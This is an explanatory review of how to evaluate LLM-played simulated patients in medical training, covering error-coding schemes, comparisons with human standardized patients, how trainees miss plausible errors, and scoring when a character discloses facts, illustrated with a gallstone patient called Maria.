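Holderried and colleagues coded this answer, 10 liters a week, as made up and very implausible. But plenty of healthy people drink that much, and the answer is wrong only because the script gives a different amount. Their scheme had no separate category for contradictions, so an evaluator can't tell from the results how many answers contradicted the script. A smaller contradiction, such as a weight loss of 8 kilograms instead of 10, might have been coded as plausible.

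Answers that used made-up information were implausible more often (11 of 140, or 7.9%) than those that used stated or implied information (3 of 714, or 0.4%). A fuller case sheet should therefore prevent many implausible answers. The researchers reviewed 301 question-answer pairs where the script covered the question only partly or not at all. In 146 of these, they decided that the script needed more detail or a new entry, for example on diet, exercise, pain or travel. The other questions had no bearing on the case.

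A follow-up study, *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking* (Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, with 106 students. The researchers coded 410 question-answer pairs from the first fifth of the conversations. They rated 407 answers as plausible and none as implausible, and couldn't rate the other three.

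GPT-4 may not account for all of the improvement, because the script also covered more of the questions (86.3%, up from about 60%), which would have helped the older model too. The first study's overall error rate predicts about eight implausible answers in 410, but applying its error rates to the second study's mix of questions predicts about three. Over half of the improvement could therefore have come from the better match between script and questions. GPT-4 probably helped as well, since the second study found none rather than three.

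In the follow-up, the researchers also stopped coding whether an answer followed the script or was made up, and coded instead whether it matched the question. A made-up answer can still match the question, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-4 made things up.

### Omissions, repetitions and what to count

Yi and Kim (2025), in *The feasibility of using generative artificial intelligence for history taking*, counted a patient's omissions as errors. Three AI experts and two medical educators interviewed a Korean LLM playing a patient with a urinary problem. Yi and Kim then coded faults in its 96 answers as inarticulate (fragmented, partial or repetitive), hallucinated (nonsensical, inaccurate or misleading), or missing important information. In one hallucination, the patient said he took no medication after earlier saying that he did.

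Yi and Kim report that 34 of the 1,325 words (2.6%) were implausible. That figure is hard to use because a word isn't a natural unit for an error. "I'm not taking any medication" is five words long, and if it is false, the whole answer is false. Only 7 words (0.5%) were hallucinations, but they could have made more than one answer wrong. Omissions leave no words to count, but Yi and Kim counted each one as a single word and added the four they found to the total. Those four omissions equal 0.3% of the words but could affect up to 4.2% of the 96 answers.

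Repetition should also be classed separately from the other two faults. A patient who says the same thing twice is tedious, and perhaps unrealistic, but hasn't given the student a wrong fact. Combining repetition with hallucinations in a single percentage hides the more important number, since the inarticulate answers made up 23 of the 34 words.

### Contradicted and unsupported facts

Researchers who check written medical summaries distinguish facts that conflict with the source notes from facts that have no basis in them. The first two schemes do not. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two sixth-year medical students compare summaries written for patients with the hospital notes behind them. The students labelled conflicting facts as contradicted and facts with no basis as unsupported. They also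 had a label for incorrect facts but never used it.

Contradictions were rare. The students marked 286 facts in 100 summaries written by doctors, of which 15 were contradictions. In 100 summaries written by LLMs, they marked 114, of which 7 were contradictions. Nearly all the other marked facts were unsupported. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that the unsupported facts in the doctors' summaries were usually not errors, because the doctors may have known things about their patients that the selected notes didn't include.

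This reasoning does not apply to Maria. A hospital summary describes a real person, so an unsupported statement in it is either true or false, even if the notes can't settle which. Maria exists only in her case sheet, so if the sheet doesn't mention alcohol, there is no fact about how much she drinks until someone invents one. *CuraView* (2026), which describes software for checking clinical documents, treats invented events as suspicious when the patient's record contains no evidence for them. In a simulator, that rule would flag much of an ordinary conversation. An evaluator has to ask instead whether the new detail fits the rest of the case and whether it would change what a good student does next.

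*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to each sentence a simulated patient says. The patients come from real emergency department records, which the researchers turned into profiles of 24 items. An LLM first decides whether a sentence contains information or is something else, such as a pleasantry or a question. If it contains information, the LLM finds the related profile items and decides whether the sentence agrees or conflicts with them. If the sentence also includes a detail that the profile doesn't mention, the LLM marks it as unsupported and rates the detail's plausibility from 1 to 4.

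The paper calls a sentence "supported" if it relates to a profile item, even if it contradicts that item, which is slightly confusing. The share of these sentences that contradicted the profile ranged from 1.9% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.1% for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. Depending on the model, 32% to 49% of the informative sentences contained something that wasn't in the profile.

Four clinicians then rated the plausibility of Llama 3.3 70B's additions at an average of 3.91 out of 4. Each clinician read about 616 added sentences from 39 conversations, or about 16 per conversation. Many were no doubt trivial, but the plausibility score doesn't measure importance. Suppose Maria says that she drinks a bottle of wine most nights. Many patients do, so a clinician would rightly rate the statement a 4, but it would also lead the student to look for pancreatitis or liver disease.

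Kyung and colleagues deliberately allowed additions. They argue that a patient who answers "I don't know" to everything outside the profile restricts the doctor to questions that the case author anticipated. The simulated patient in *Think Like a Doctor* is stricter, answering from labelled fields and otherwise saying that it is unsure. Three people checked all 265 of its replies in 45 conversations, and only two (0.75%) contradicted the profile. However, this approach can make the patient seem confused, for example when it is unsure whether it has pets, which a real patient would know.

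Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, counted individual medical concepts, such as a diagnosis or a drug. Their simulated patients, built from health records, talked to software that recommends antidepressants. Of 8,210 concepts, 96.6% were accurate, 1.1% were inaccurate and 2.3% were unsupported. The last figure is not comparable with the 32% to 49% in *PatientSim*, which classified whole sentences. A remark about a patient's grandchildren can make a sentence unsupported, but it adds nothing to a count of medical concepts.

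Their patients also differed in how much they knew about health. A patient with limited knowledge might call fluoxetine "my morning pill for my nerves", and the simulator turns "individual psychotherapy" into "talked to someone". Both phrases lose detail, but some patients would speak this way, so a coder should count them as accurate unless the student asks for the name of the drug and the case sheet says the patient knows it.

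### One set of categories

The schemes differ in what they count as well as in the errors they recognize.

| Scheme | What it counts | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Holderried and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Question and answer | Script covers the question, partly covers it, or doesn't; answer is stated, implied or made up; plausibility from −2 to +2 |
| Holderried and colleagues, GPT-4 | Question and answer | Script covers the question, partly covers it, or doesn't; answer matches the question; plausibility from −1 to +1 |
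| Yi and Kim | Words | Inarticulate or repetitive; hallucination; missing information |
| Hegselmann and colleagues | Phrases | Unsupported (nine kinds); contradicted; incorrect |
| Kyung and colleagues | Sentences | Agrees or conflicts with the profile; unsupported, with plausibility from 1 to 4 |
| Shawon and colleagues | Medical concepts | Accurate; inaccurate; unsupported |

None of the schemes has a code for knowledge that the character could not have, although BaHammam's dental patient showed such knowledge by explaining a technical term a student had used. Only Yi and Kim record omissions, and none of the schemes separates additions that matter from those that don't. The next table combines the schemes and fills these gaps, with one reply from Maria for each category.

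| Category | Definition | Maria's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the case sheet | Conflicts with a fact or belief on the sheet | Asked when the pain began: "A couple of months ago." |
| Unsupported addition, harmless | Adds a detail that the sheet neither states nor rules out and that would not change what a good student does next | Asked about her job: "I cook at a primary school." |
| Unsupported addition, clinically relevant | Adds a detail of this kind that would change what a good student does next | Asked about alcohol: "A bottle of wine, most nights." |
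| Omission | Leaves out a fact on the sheet that the question called for | Asked about medicines and allergies: "Just ibuprofen, for my knee." |
| Medical implausibility | Describes something that cannot happen to the body, or almost never does | Asked about her weight: "I've lost 30 kilos since this started." |
| Contradiction of an earlier turn | Conflicts with something the character has already said | Asked if the pain affects her work: "I haven't worked for a year." |
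| Knowledge the character could not have | Uses facts or terms that this person would not know | Asked what the pain is like: "It's biliary colic, from a stone blocking the duct." |

A reply can belong to more than one category. Maria's weight loss is both an unsupported addition and an implausible reply, and a coder should record both because the remedies differ. The author can add her weight to the case sheet so that the LLM doesn't have to supply it. Implausible replies on other topics may need a different LLM or a check on each reply before the student hears it.

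Maria's last reply is medically correct and agrees with the diagnosis on the case sheet, so a coder who looked only for false statements would pass it. It is inaccurate because she doesn't know the diagnosis. It also gives the diagnosis away too soon, which is a separate fault because a patient who did know the diagnosis could do the same.

Whether an addition is harmless depends on the case. Maria's job at a school has no bearing on gallstones, but it would matter a lot if her case were about food poisoning, because the student would have to tell her to stay away from the kitchen. Coders therefore need to know the diagnosis and the learning goals, and a list of "safe topics" written for one case will not work for the next.

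Two more of Maria's replies are harder to code. The student asks whether her urine has become darker, and she says, "No, nothing like that." The case sheet doesn't mention urine. Dark urine would suggest that a stone was blocking the main bile duct, so by the definitions in the table, her answer is a clinically relevant addition. But most people without urinary symptoms would say this, and Shin's team would have accepted it, because they treated every symptom missing from a profile as absent. Both views are reasonable. If whoever writes the case sheet adds that Maria has no symptoms other than those listed, her reply will follow the sheet.

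The student also asks how long an attack lasts, and Maria says, "Oh, it goes on for hours." The sheet gives about an hour. People in pain exaggerate, so her answer might be realistic. But gallstone pain that really lasts more than about six hours can mean that the gallbladder is inflamed, which needs urgent treatment, so the coder has to read on. If the student asks her to be more exact and she says, "Well, an hour, I suppose," the first answer was ordinary vagueness. If she says the last attack went on from dinner until dawn, she has contradicted the sheet. If the student never follows up, the coder should mark the reply as unclear.

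Coders will disagree about such cases, and the extent depends partly on the case sheet. The two medical students in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues worked from free-text notes and took 12 to 18 minutes per summary. Before discussing their labels, they had both marked only 54% of the final errors in the doctors' summaries and 59% of those in the LLMs' summaries. Shawon and colleagues numbered every fact in a profile, and their coders agreed with a kappa of 0.73. In *Think Like a Doctor*, where coders only had to compare replies with labelled fields, agreement was 0.98 (AC1), although AC1 is bound to be high when almost every reply is correct. A case sheet with separate, numbered facts makes coding faster and more consistent, and adds little work for its author.

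Contradictions are also simpler to look for than omissions, because whether the patient has omitted something depends on what the student asked. If the student never asks about allergies, Maria hasn't omitted hers. Kyung and colleagues also had an LLM rebuild each patient's profile from the finished conversation, and 69% to 76% of the items could be compared with the original. The missing items can't be counted as omissions by the patient, because the doctor, also an LLM, seldom asked about things like occupation and exercise.

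### How accurately people play patients

An error rate of 2% or 6% means little unless we know how often trained people make the same mistakes. Tamblyn (1989), in *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence*, measured this rate in examinations for senior medical students at the University of Manitoba and Southern Illinois University. For each case, teachers listed 7 to 31 essential features of the real patient it was based on. Trained raters then watched videotapes and checked whether the standardized patient had presented each feature correctly. They left out the roughly 30% of features that the student never asked about or examined.

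In 1987, 49 standardized patients presented 15 cases in 451 taped encounters. On average, they presented 90.2% of a case's essential features accurately. The average for a case ranged from about 71% to over 99%, and only 7 of the 49 patients made no errors. Over two years and 839 encounters, 13 of 89 patients were fully accurate. These errors may have affected students' marks, because Tamblyn found that competence scores tended to be higher when the patient was less accurate.

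Two people trained by the same person to play the same patient differed in accuracy by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about as much as two people trained at different universities (5.5 points).

The patients were more reliable in what they said than in what they showed. They presented 75% of the medical history features correctly in every encounter, compared with 43% of the emotional features and 38% of the physical signs. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, which examined four stations in high-stakes examinations, found a similar pattern. People playing the same case differed in their facial expressions but mostly did not differ in what they said.

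LLM patients seem to reproduce the facts in the case sheet at least as accurately as trained people do. Contradictions affected 1.1% of medical concepts in one study and 1.9% to 6.1% of relevant sentences in another, compared with about 10% of essential features for Tamblyn's trained patients. This isn't surprising, because the software sends the LLM the case sheet with every question, while a person has to remember it. The comparison is rough, though, because Tamblyn's figure covers only the most important features and includes physical signs and emotions, which a text-only patient doesn't have to act out. The questions in the two LLM studies also came from software instead of students.

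We have no comparable human figure for unsupported additions. Tamblyn's raters checked only the features on their list, so a standardized patient who made up a drinking habit would have lost no points. Standardized patients surely improvise too, but they may be better than LLMs at sensing which inventions would mislead a student. A fair test would give an LLM and several trained people the same case sheet, have students interview all of them, and code every reply with the same categories.

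Tamblyn also separated errors that a patient made in every encounter from errors made only in some. Of 116 features that patients got wrong at least once, 38 were wrong every time, which suggested a fault in the training, and 78 were wrong only some of the time. Evaluators can make the same distinction with an LLM by asking one question in 20 separate conversations. If Maria says "two months" in all 20, something in her case sheet or instructions is probably causing the error, and the author can correct it. If she says it in only two, the wording may be fine and the error due to chance. A teacher who tried the question once would probably have missed it.

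## Plausible but wrong statements: why they are missed and what they may teach

Suppose a student asks Maria whether eating affects her pain. According to her case sheet, the attacks follow fatty meals, but the LLM generates the reply, "It comes on when I'm hungry, and it eases off once I've had something." People with an ulcer just below the stomach often describe their pain this way, and Maria thinks she has an ulcer, so the reply sounds plausible. The student writes down "ulcer". When the software gives the diagnosis as gallstones at the end of the exercise, the student concludes that food can relieve gallstone pain, and nobody corrects this because nobody has noticed the LLM's mistake.

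The concern about such errors rests on four claims:

1. LLMs make errors that sound right.
2. Trainees don't know enough to notice them.
3. People learn from what they meet in practice, including the false parts.
4. One simulator can repeat an error to hundreds of trainees.

Each claim has some evidence behind it, but no published study seems to have measured whether a virtual patient's error leaves trainees with a lasting false belief or makes them worse at their work. There is also little research on the wider problem. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review from November 2026, covers 21 sources, of which only five are empirical studies or evaluations of models.

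### Errors that sound right

An LLM writes text that is likely in its context, so when it gets a fact wrong, the error tends to fit the context too. An actor who has forgotten a detail may hesitate or look uncomfortable, but Maria gives her wrong answer as fluently as her right ones.

Teaching cases written by LLMs have the same problem. Sketchy, a company that sells expert-reviewed clinical cases, reports that a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in *BMC Medical Education* found inaccuracies in nearly one in six generated cases. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the same study, gives the figure as 16.67% and describes two of the faulty cases, which ChatGPT wrote for ophthalmology students. One, about a chalazion (a lump in the eyelid), included findings from high-frequency ultrasound, which doctors don't normally use for that condition. The other gave results from an examination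 of the eye's drainage angle, although the patient's cornea was swollen, which usually makes the angle hard to see. A student who has examined few eyes would be unlikely to notice either error.

The one-in-six figure is imprecise. If the two faulty cases in the summary were the only ones, the study had 12 cases, and two out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The figure also counts cases with errors, not individual errors. If each case had 30 statements, an error rate of only about 0.6% per statement would produce an error in about one case in six. The cases were also written material, which a teacher can correct before students see it.

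LLMs have also improved. When Holderried's team tested GPT-4, they rated none of its 410 coded replies as implausible. But a plausibility rating would not catch the error in Maria's hunger pain, which would be plausible in another patient. Lower error rates could make the remaining errors harder to catch, since trainees have less reason to check a simulated patient who is nearly always right.

### Why trainees miss them

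Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. The 177 participants could consult an online textbook and a search engine, and they were offered a small cash bonus for reporting problems with a button under every reply. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. When they encountered errors, they got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for participants whose chatbot made none. Although the study was not fully randomized and the groups may have differed in other ways, this gap is very large.

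Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't help a beginner who has wrong beliefs or none. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

Doctors in training did not do much better. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, showed 137 trainee general practitioners in China GPT-4o's answers to medical exam questions, half of them right and half wrong. The sessions were held in groups to stop the trainees from looking things up. The typical trainee accepted 86% of the right answers but rejected only 26% of the wrong ones. The abstract gives 55% as the trainees' accuracy in detecting errors, but that figure includes the right answers they accepted.

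GPT-4o did worst on the clinical cases, where experts judged just 44.2% of its responses to be sound. The trainees were also worst at judging its answers to these cases, so they were least able to catch the errors there.

Both studies used a chatbot that seemed to be an authority on its subject. No student treats a patient as an authority on medicine, which could limit how far the findings apply, but patients are the authority on their own symptoms. If Maria says that hunger brings on her pain, even a professor of surgery would believe her. A trainee who knows medicine can spot an implausible claim, such as having lost 30 kilograms in three weeks, and one who listens carefully can notice when Maria contradicts something she said earlier. But no trainee, however knowledgeable, can tell when she contradicts the case sheet, because trainees never see it.

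### Learning from false material

The closest research to a student's encounter with Maria may be about fiction, since readers know that a story is invented, just as students know that she is. In *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), people read short stories that contained information about the real world and used that information in a general knowledge test a little later.

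In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), participants answered general knowledge questions, then read stories containing errors. On a later test, they repeated some of the errors in answer to questions they had previously got right, including ones they had been most confident about. Reading the errors had as large an effect for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't. A student who has learned what gallstone pain is like could therefore still pick up the wrong description from Maria.

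The effect may be smaller in a simulator. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* points out that readers absorbed in a story may miss errors because they have less access to what they know, but they also concentrate on how events fit together and may not remember incidental facts. Medical students will also hear lectures and meet real patients with gallstones later, and any of these could correct a mistake. However, Maria's pain isn't incidental, because the student has to use it to reach a diagnosis, and people probably remember what they have had to reason with.

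Other experiments have found that people can learn from an AI that is often wrong. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), students discussed physics with GPT-4o, which the researchers presented as a peer. They improved more on a test of basic mechanics than students who talked to it about historical figures in physics, even though GPT-4o got up to 40% of the test's questions wrong. This shows that a flawed discussion of the subject can be better than none, but the errors may still have done harm, which the experiment couldn't measure because no group had the same discussion without them.

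Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, did include such a group. They randomly assigned 252 learners to work on 12 math problems with either no feedback or LLM feedback that never, half the time or always contained errors. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still gained more than those who got no feedback. They also spent longer on the problems, were more confused and rated the feedback as less accurate, so Steinbach's team think these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

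This is the best evidence against the concern, but it may not apply to virtual patients. A learner can check a math solution by working through it, but can't check what Maria says about her pain that way. The learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly, and their situation is closer to using a simulator, because a virtual patient also mixes errors with correct replies, though it makes far fewer errors. One non-significant result is weak evidence, but it is consistent with errors doing more harm when they are harder to notice.

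A wrong reply can also spoil the exercise without teaching a false fact. *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios* warns that errors in interactive cases can change the order and consequences of a learner's decisions. After hearing about the hunger pain, Maria's student might spend the rest of the interview asking about ulcers and never practice what the case was meant to teach.

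### How often a class would hear an error

Suppose 2% of a virtual patient's replies contain an error. If errors are independent, the chance that 30 replies are all right is

0.98³⁰ = 0.55

That leaves a 45% chance of at least one error. If 200 students each have one such conversation, about 90 of them will hear at least one error, and the class will hear about 120 errors in total. If the students reported errors as rarely as Li's participants did, they would report only 18 of the 120.

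Checking replies beforehand gives less reassurance than teachers might expect. Suppose a teacher reads 50 replies and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 50 clean replies is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 5.8% (the rule of three gives a similar figure, 3/50 or 6%). The teacher therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 6%, at which 84% of 30-reply conversations would contain at least one error.

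These figures change if errors cluster, as they probably do. Once Maria has said that food eases her pain, she is likely to repeat it and add details that fit. At a 2% error rate, a 30-reply conversation contains 0.6 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of three, a conversation would contain 0.2 groups on average, and about 18% of conversations would contain an error, instead of 45%. Fewer students would hear an error, but those who did would hear a consistent false story, which is more convincing than a single slip.

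Clustering also makes a sample less informative. If the teacher's 50 replies came from just two conversations, they are not 50 independent checks. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is how strongly errors in the same conversation are correlated. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 50 replies are worth about 15 independent ones. The teacher can then rule out only error rates above about 18%.

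The simplest solution is to count conversations. If a teacher reads 60 complete conversations and finds no errors, then by the rule of three at most about 5% of conversations contain one, however the errors cluster within them. The teacher would have to read 1,800 replies. The conversations should also come from real students, because errors are more common on topics the case sheet doesn't cover, and a teacher who wrote the sheet will tend to ask about what is on it.

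An error in the instructions can reach every student. If a badly worded line makes Maria say that food eases the pain, all 200 students who ask will hear it, and when they compare notes, their agreement will seem to confirm it. A human actor who misremembers the case misleads only the students that actor meets. But errors in the instructions are also the easiest to find and correct. Occasional errors reach fewer students, who may become suspicious when their notes don't match.

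### Errors that people notice

An error that trainees notice is less likely to teach them anything false, but it can damage their trust. *CandorMD* (Lin, Sabour and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice simulator in which clinicians practice telling patients about medical errors. Twelve people tried it: four clinicians, two hospital risk managers, three communication researchers and three patient advocates. One of the communication researchers said that small errors, such as calling a patient by the wrong name, "can really damage trust", and thought the tool had captured this well. The remark seems to be about a clinician's slip, but a simulated patient that got its own name wrong would presumably lose a trainee's trust too.

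Losing some trust may be useful, since the less trusting participants in the statistics study caught more errors. But in a role-play, a student who has caught Maria contradicting herself may blame the software for the next odd thing she says, whereas an odd answer from a real patient is often the one to follow up.

The people who tried CandorMD also noticed a problem that a beginner might miss. The system sometimes nudged them to explain the error, apologize and promise improvements all at once, which could lead a clinician to promise too much or invent details not yet established. Another communication researcher advised saying "I don't know yet" and offering to find out. The rush may be partly due to how little time the conversation allows, since the simulated patient is instructed to start looking for a way to end it after its second turn and to finish by its fourth or fifth.

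A trainee who had never had such a conversation might mistake the rushed version for good practice. An evaluator who checked every reply against the case sheet would also miss the problem, because it can occur even when all the patient's statements are true.

### Which errors matter most

An error count gives every error the same weight. Suppose that in 200 conversations Maria, a simulated patient with gallstones, invents a job 90 times and says that food eases her pain four times. The invented job looks like the bigger problem because it occurs more often, but it has no effect on the case, while the statement about food could leave four students with a false idea about gallstones.

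Evaluators of medical chatbots already rate the consequences of an answer separately from its correctness. In *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, for example, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) scored LLMs' written answers to ophthalmology questions for potential harm as well as for correctness, completeness and bias. Their scale would need adapting for a simulator, because the simulated patient can't be harmed and the concern is what the trainee learns.

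This changes how some errors rank in seriousness. A real patient who forgot to mention a penicillin allergy could die. If Maria leaves hers out when a student asks, the student has still asked the right question and learned nothing false about medicine. The omission matters mainly if someone marks the exercise, because the student may lose a point for missing the allergy.

Wrong advice from a simulated senior colleague is probably the most urgent error to address, since trainees will take it as instruction, and Yanagita found more serious faults in generated doctors than in generated patients. Replies that attach the wrong symptom to a diagnosis the student later learns, as with Maria's hunger pain, come next. Errors that affect only marks matter a lot in an examination but very little in ungraded practice. Invented details like the job are usually less urgent.

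### Review, debriefing, warnings and error-spotting

Expert review before use works well for anything written in advance. A specialist would probably have caught both of the ophthalmology errors by reading the cases. Review can't cover live replies. But developers can keep the most important facts out of the LLM's control, as Borckardt and colleagues did by fixing the medical record and answer key in advance. Students' short-term knowledge rose in their trial, even though nobody checked the replies one by one. Borckardt and colleagues didn't count errors in the dialogue, so the trial can't show whether students heard any, or whether the fixed material would have corrected them.

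Reviewers can also concentrate on the few answers the diagnosis depends on. For Maria, these are when the pain comes, how long it lasts and what relieves it. Asking about these points in many conversations would probably reveal more than reading the same number of replies to miscellaneous questions.

Debriefing is a discussion after the exercise, usually led by a teacher. Borckardt's team list it among the practices that recent research recommends for making simulation effective. It is a natural time to correct an error, but only if someone knows about it. Maria's student would truthfully report hearing that food eased her pain, and a teacher who knew the case might well assume that the student had misheard. To check, the teacher needs the transcript, which Borckardt's system keeps.

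Reading every transcript would take up much of the time the simulator was meant to save. A quicker option is to give students the case sheet after the interview and have them mark where Maria's answers differ from it. This makes it fairly easy to find contradictions that no student could have detected during the conversation. No trial seems to have tested whether this or any other debriefing removes false beliefs that students have learned from a virtual patient.

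Warnings are easy to add but don't seem to do much on their own. In *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006), telling readers that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories less. Giving warned readers simpler stories, which should have left them more attention for spotting errors, did not help either. Li's participants missed most errors despite a reporting button and a bonus.

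Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried changing the chatbot's replies instead. When it always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A simulated patient who doubted everything she said would also be unconvincing. Shorter replies seem more promising, because they helped learners detect logical errors, and physicians already complain that simulated patients talk too much.

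Having people look for errors works better than warning them. In their third experiment, Marsh and Fazio had readers check for errors as they read, which reduced but did not eliminate the errors they later repeated. According to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the study, readers checked after every sentence and still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed.

Stopping to check every reply would ruin an interview, because the student should be listening to the patient. Students could instead check a transcript afterwards, in which the teacher has planted some errors. The teacher should count the correct replies they flag as well as the errors they find, because a student who marks everything as wrong will find every error. The trainees Zhou's team tested accepted nearly everything, so a score based only on correct answers accepted would have made them look excellent.

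Tiffany Li suggests waiting to introduce chatbots until students have learned the basics. This makes sense for spotting errors, which is hard to do without knowing the subject. It may protect students less during ordinary practice, because the readers in *Creating illusions of knowledge* absorbed errors about things they already knew.

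## Appropriateness: disclosure, difficulty and staying in role

Maria can spoil an exercise without getting anything wrong. A student asks what brings her in, and she says, "I get this pain under my right ribs after anything fatty. It lasts about an hour, and I feel sick but I don't throw up." All of this agrees with her case sheet, and some real patients do tell the whole story at once. But if the exercise was about taking a history, most of it is over after one question, because the student already knows the pain's location, trigger, duration and accompanying symptoms.

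The same answer would suit an exercise in explaining an operation, where the student needs the history quickly to get to the difficult part. Appropriateness is the fit between a character's behaviour and the training goal, so evaluators can't judge it from a transcript alone.

### Controlling what a character reveals

A simulated patient tends to say more than the question calls for, because the LLM can usually draw on the whole case sheet and its developers trained it to be helpful. Newer models still do this. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, played the patients in 30 psychiatric cases. Two psychology experts divided the interviews between them and flagged excessive disclosure in 11.

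The team then turned each case into a list of facts, each with a disclosure rule. The patient could volunteer some facts, mention others once the topic came up, save others for a direct question, and hold back sensitive ones at first. When the patient used these lists, the experts flagged excessive disclosure in only 3 of 30 interviews, and their average authenticity rating rose from 3.47 to 4.50 out of 5.

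The rules may not account for all of the improvement, because the new patients also had life stories and personality traits. They may also have been more typical of their illnesses, since the LLM that wrote their profiles had the diagnostic requirements to work from. That could explain why the experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one for 29 of the new patients and 24 of the old ones, although patients who reveal less ought to be harder to diagnose.

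Shin and colleagues tie disclosure more tightly to the question. Their software identifies which item in the patient's profile the doctor is asking about before writing a reply. If no item matches, the simulated patient expresses uncertainty or denies having the symptom. This stops the patient from volunteering information, but it may also penalize good open questions. "Is there anything else on your mind?" doesn't refer to any particular item, so the simulated patient might reveal nothing, whereas a real patient might finally mention what matters most.

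In *Patients With Personality*, Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) make disclosure depend on the patient's personality, which they describe using the six HEXACO traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, explain that the traits affect how the patient talks, how cooperative they are and which facts they disclose. Repeated, targeted questions gradually draw out more facts.

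PulseAugur's *New AI framework simulates realistic patient personalities for LLM testing*, a machine-written summary, reports that these patients were nearly as realistic as human actors and overshared significantly less than earlier simulated patients. It gives no figures for either comparison. Schlager's team designed the patients for testing clinical AI. Their drawback for training is that, according to Mohta and colleagues, their willingness to talk doesn't depend on how the doctor behaves or on any trust that develops. A student who rudely asked the same question three times might get the answer as quickly as a polite student.

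### Vague patients

A patient can also give too much away by being too precise. The newer simulator in *Think Like a Doctor* had instructions to be vague about where a symptom was, what it felt like, when it started, how long it lasted, and what made it better or worse. The older simulator usually supplied these details. This was the main difference between the replies compared by the three physicians mentioned earlier. They didn't know which simulator had written which reply, and they preferred the vaguer one by 46.3% to 24.4%.

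The physicians hardly agreed in their choices, so their comments are better evidence. They named vagueness as a key reason replies felt authentic. Two physicians who read ten complete conversations also found the vagueness plausible, though some patients abruptly revealed a symptom late in the interview or suggested their own diagnosis.

The physicians were judging realism, but vague answers can also be useful in teaching. A student who hears "my belly feels weird" has to ask where it hurts and what the pain is like. This only helps if the patient then answers more precisely, and comparing single replies can't show whether that happens. Evaluators could test it by following every vague answer with a specific question and counting how often the patient gives the missing detail.

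### Scoring disclosure against the questions

To score disclosure, an evaluator needs a list of the facts on the case sheet and the kind of question that should prompt the character to reveal each one. The evaluator then compares the facts due after each question in the transcript with the facts the character gave. A fact is early if the character gives it before any question that calls for it, even if the student asks about it later.

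In this example, Maria's pain is the only fact she should volunteer.

| The student asks about | Facts due | Facts Maria gives | Early | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her reason for coming | Pain under right ribs | Pain under right ribs; follows fatty meals | Follows fatty meals | None |
| When it began | Three weeks ago | Three weeks ago | None | None |
| Medicines and allergies | Ibuprofen; penicillin allergy | Ibuprofen | None | Penicillin allergy |
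| What she thinks is wrong | Thinks it is an ulcer; drinks milk for it | Thinks it is an ulcer; drinks milk for it; feels sick | Feels sick | None |

Maria gives seven facts, five of which were due, so 71% (5/7) of her disclosures were on time. The student's questions had made six facts due, so the student received 83% (5/6) of them. Evaluators need the first figure to detect a patient who recites the entire case sheet at the start, since she withholds nothing, and the second to detect one who never answers, since she discloses nothing early.

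An evaluator who checked only for contradictions would find no fault with this conversation. Of the two early facts, pain after fatty meals is more important because it points towards gallstones, while nausea fits dozens of conditions. Evaluators should therefore report separately whether the character gave away the facts the diagnosis depends on.

When Maria should disclose each fact is a teaching decision. A real person in her position might well mention fatty meals in her first sentence, but the teacher can have Maria withhold this until asked, so that the student practises asking.

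Harada's study of a Japanese virtual patient shows why timing needs its own score. Adding small typing errors to the questions lowered the overall score for case facts only from 0.947 to 0.941, but the share of facts that the patient gave in answer to the intended question fell from 0.946 to 0.823. The patient apparently gave almost the same information, but more of it at the wrong time. Students often make typing errors, so this problem is likely to arise in ordinary use.

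### Disclosure that the trainee has to earn

In counselling, a trainee may need to make the client willing to answer, as well as ask the right questions. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) criticises tests that reward people for covering every question, because they do not measure whether the questioner created that willingness. A trainee who read out a checklist could score as well on such a test as one who listened.

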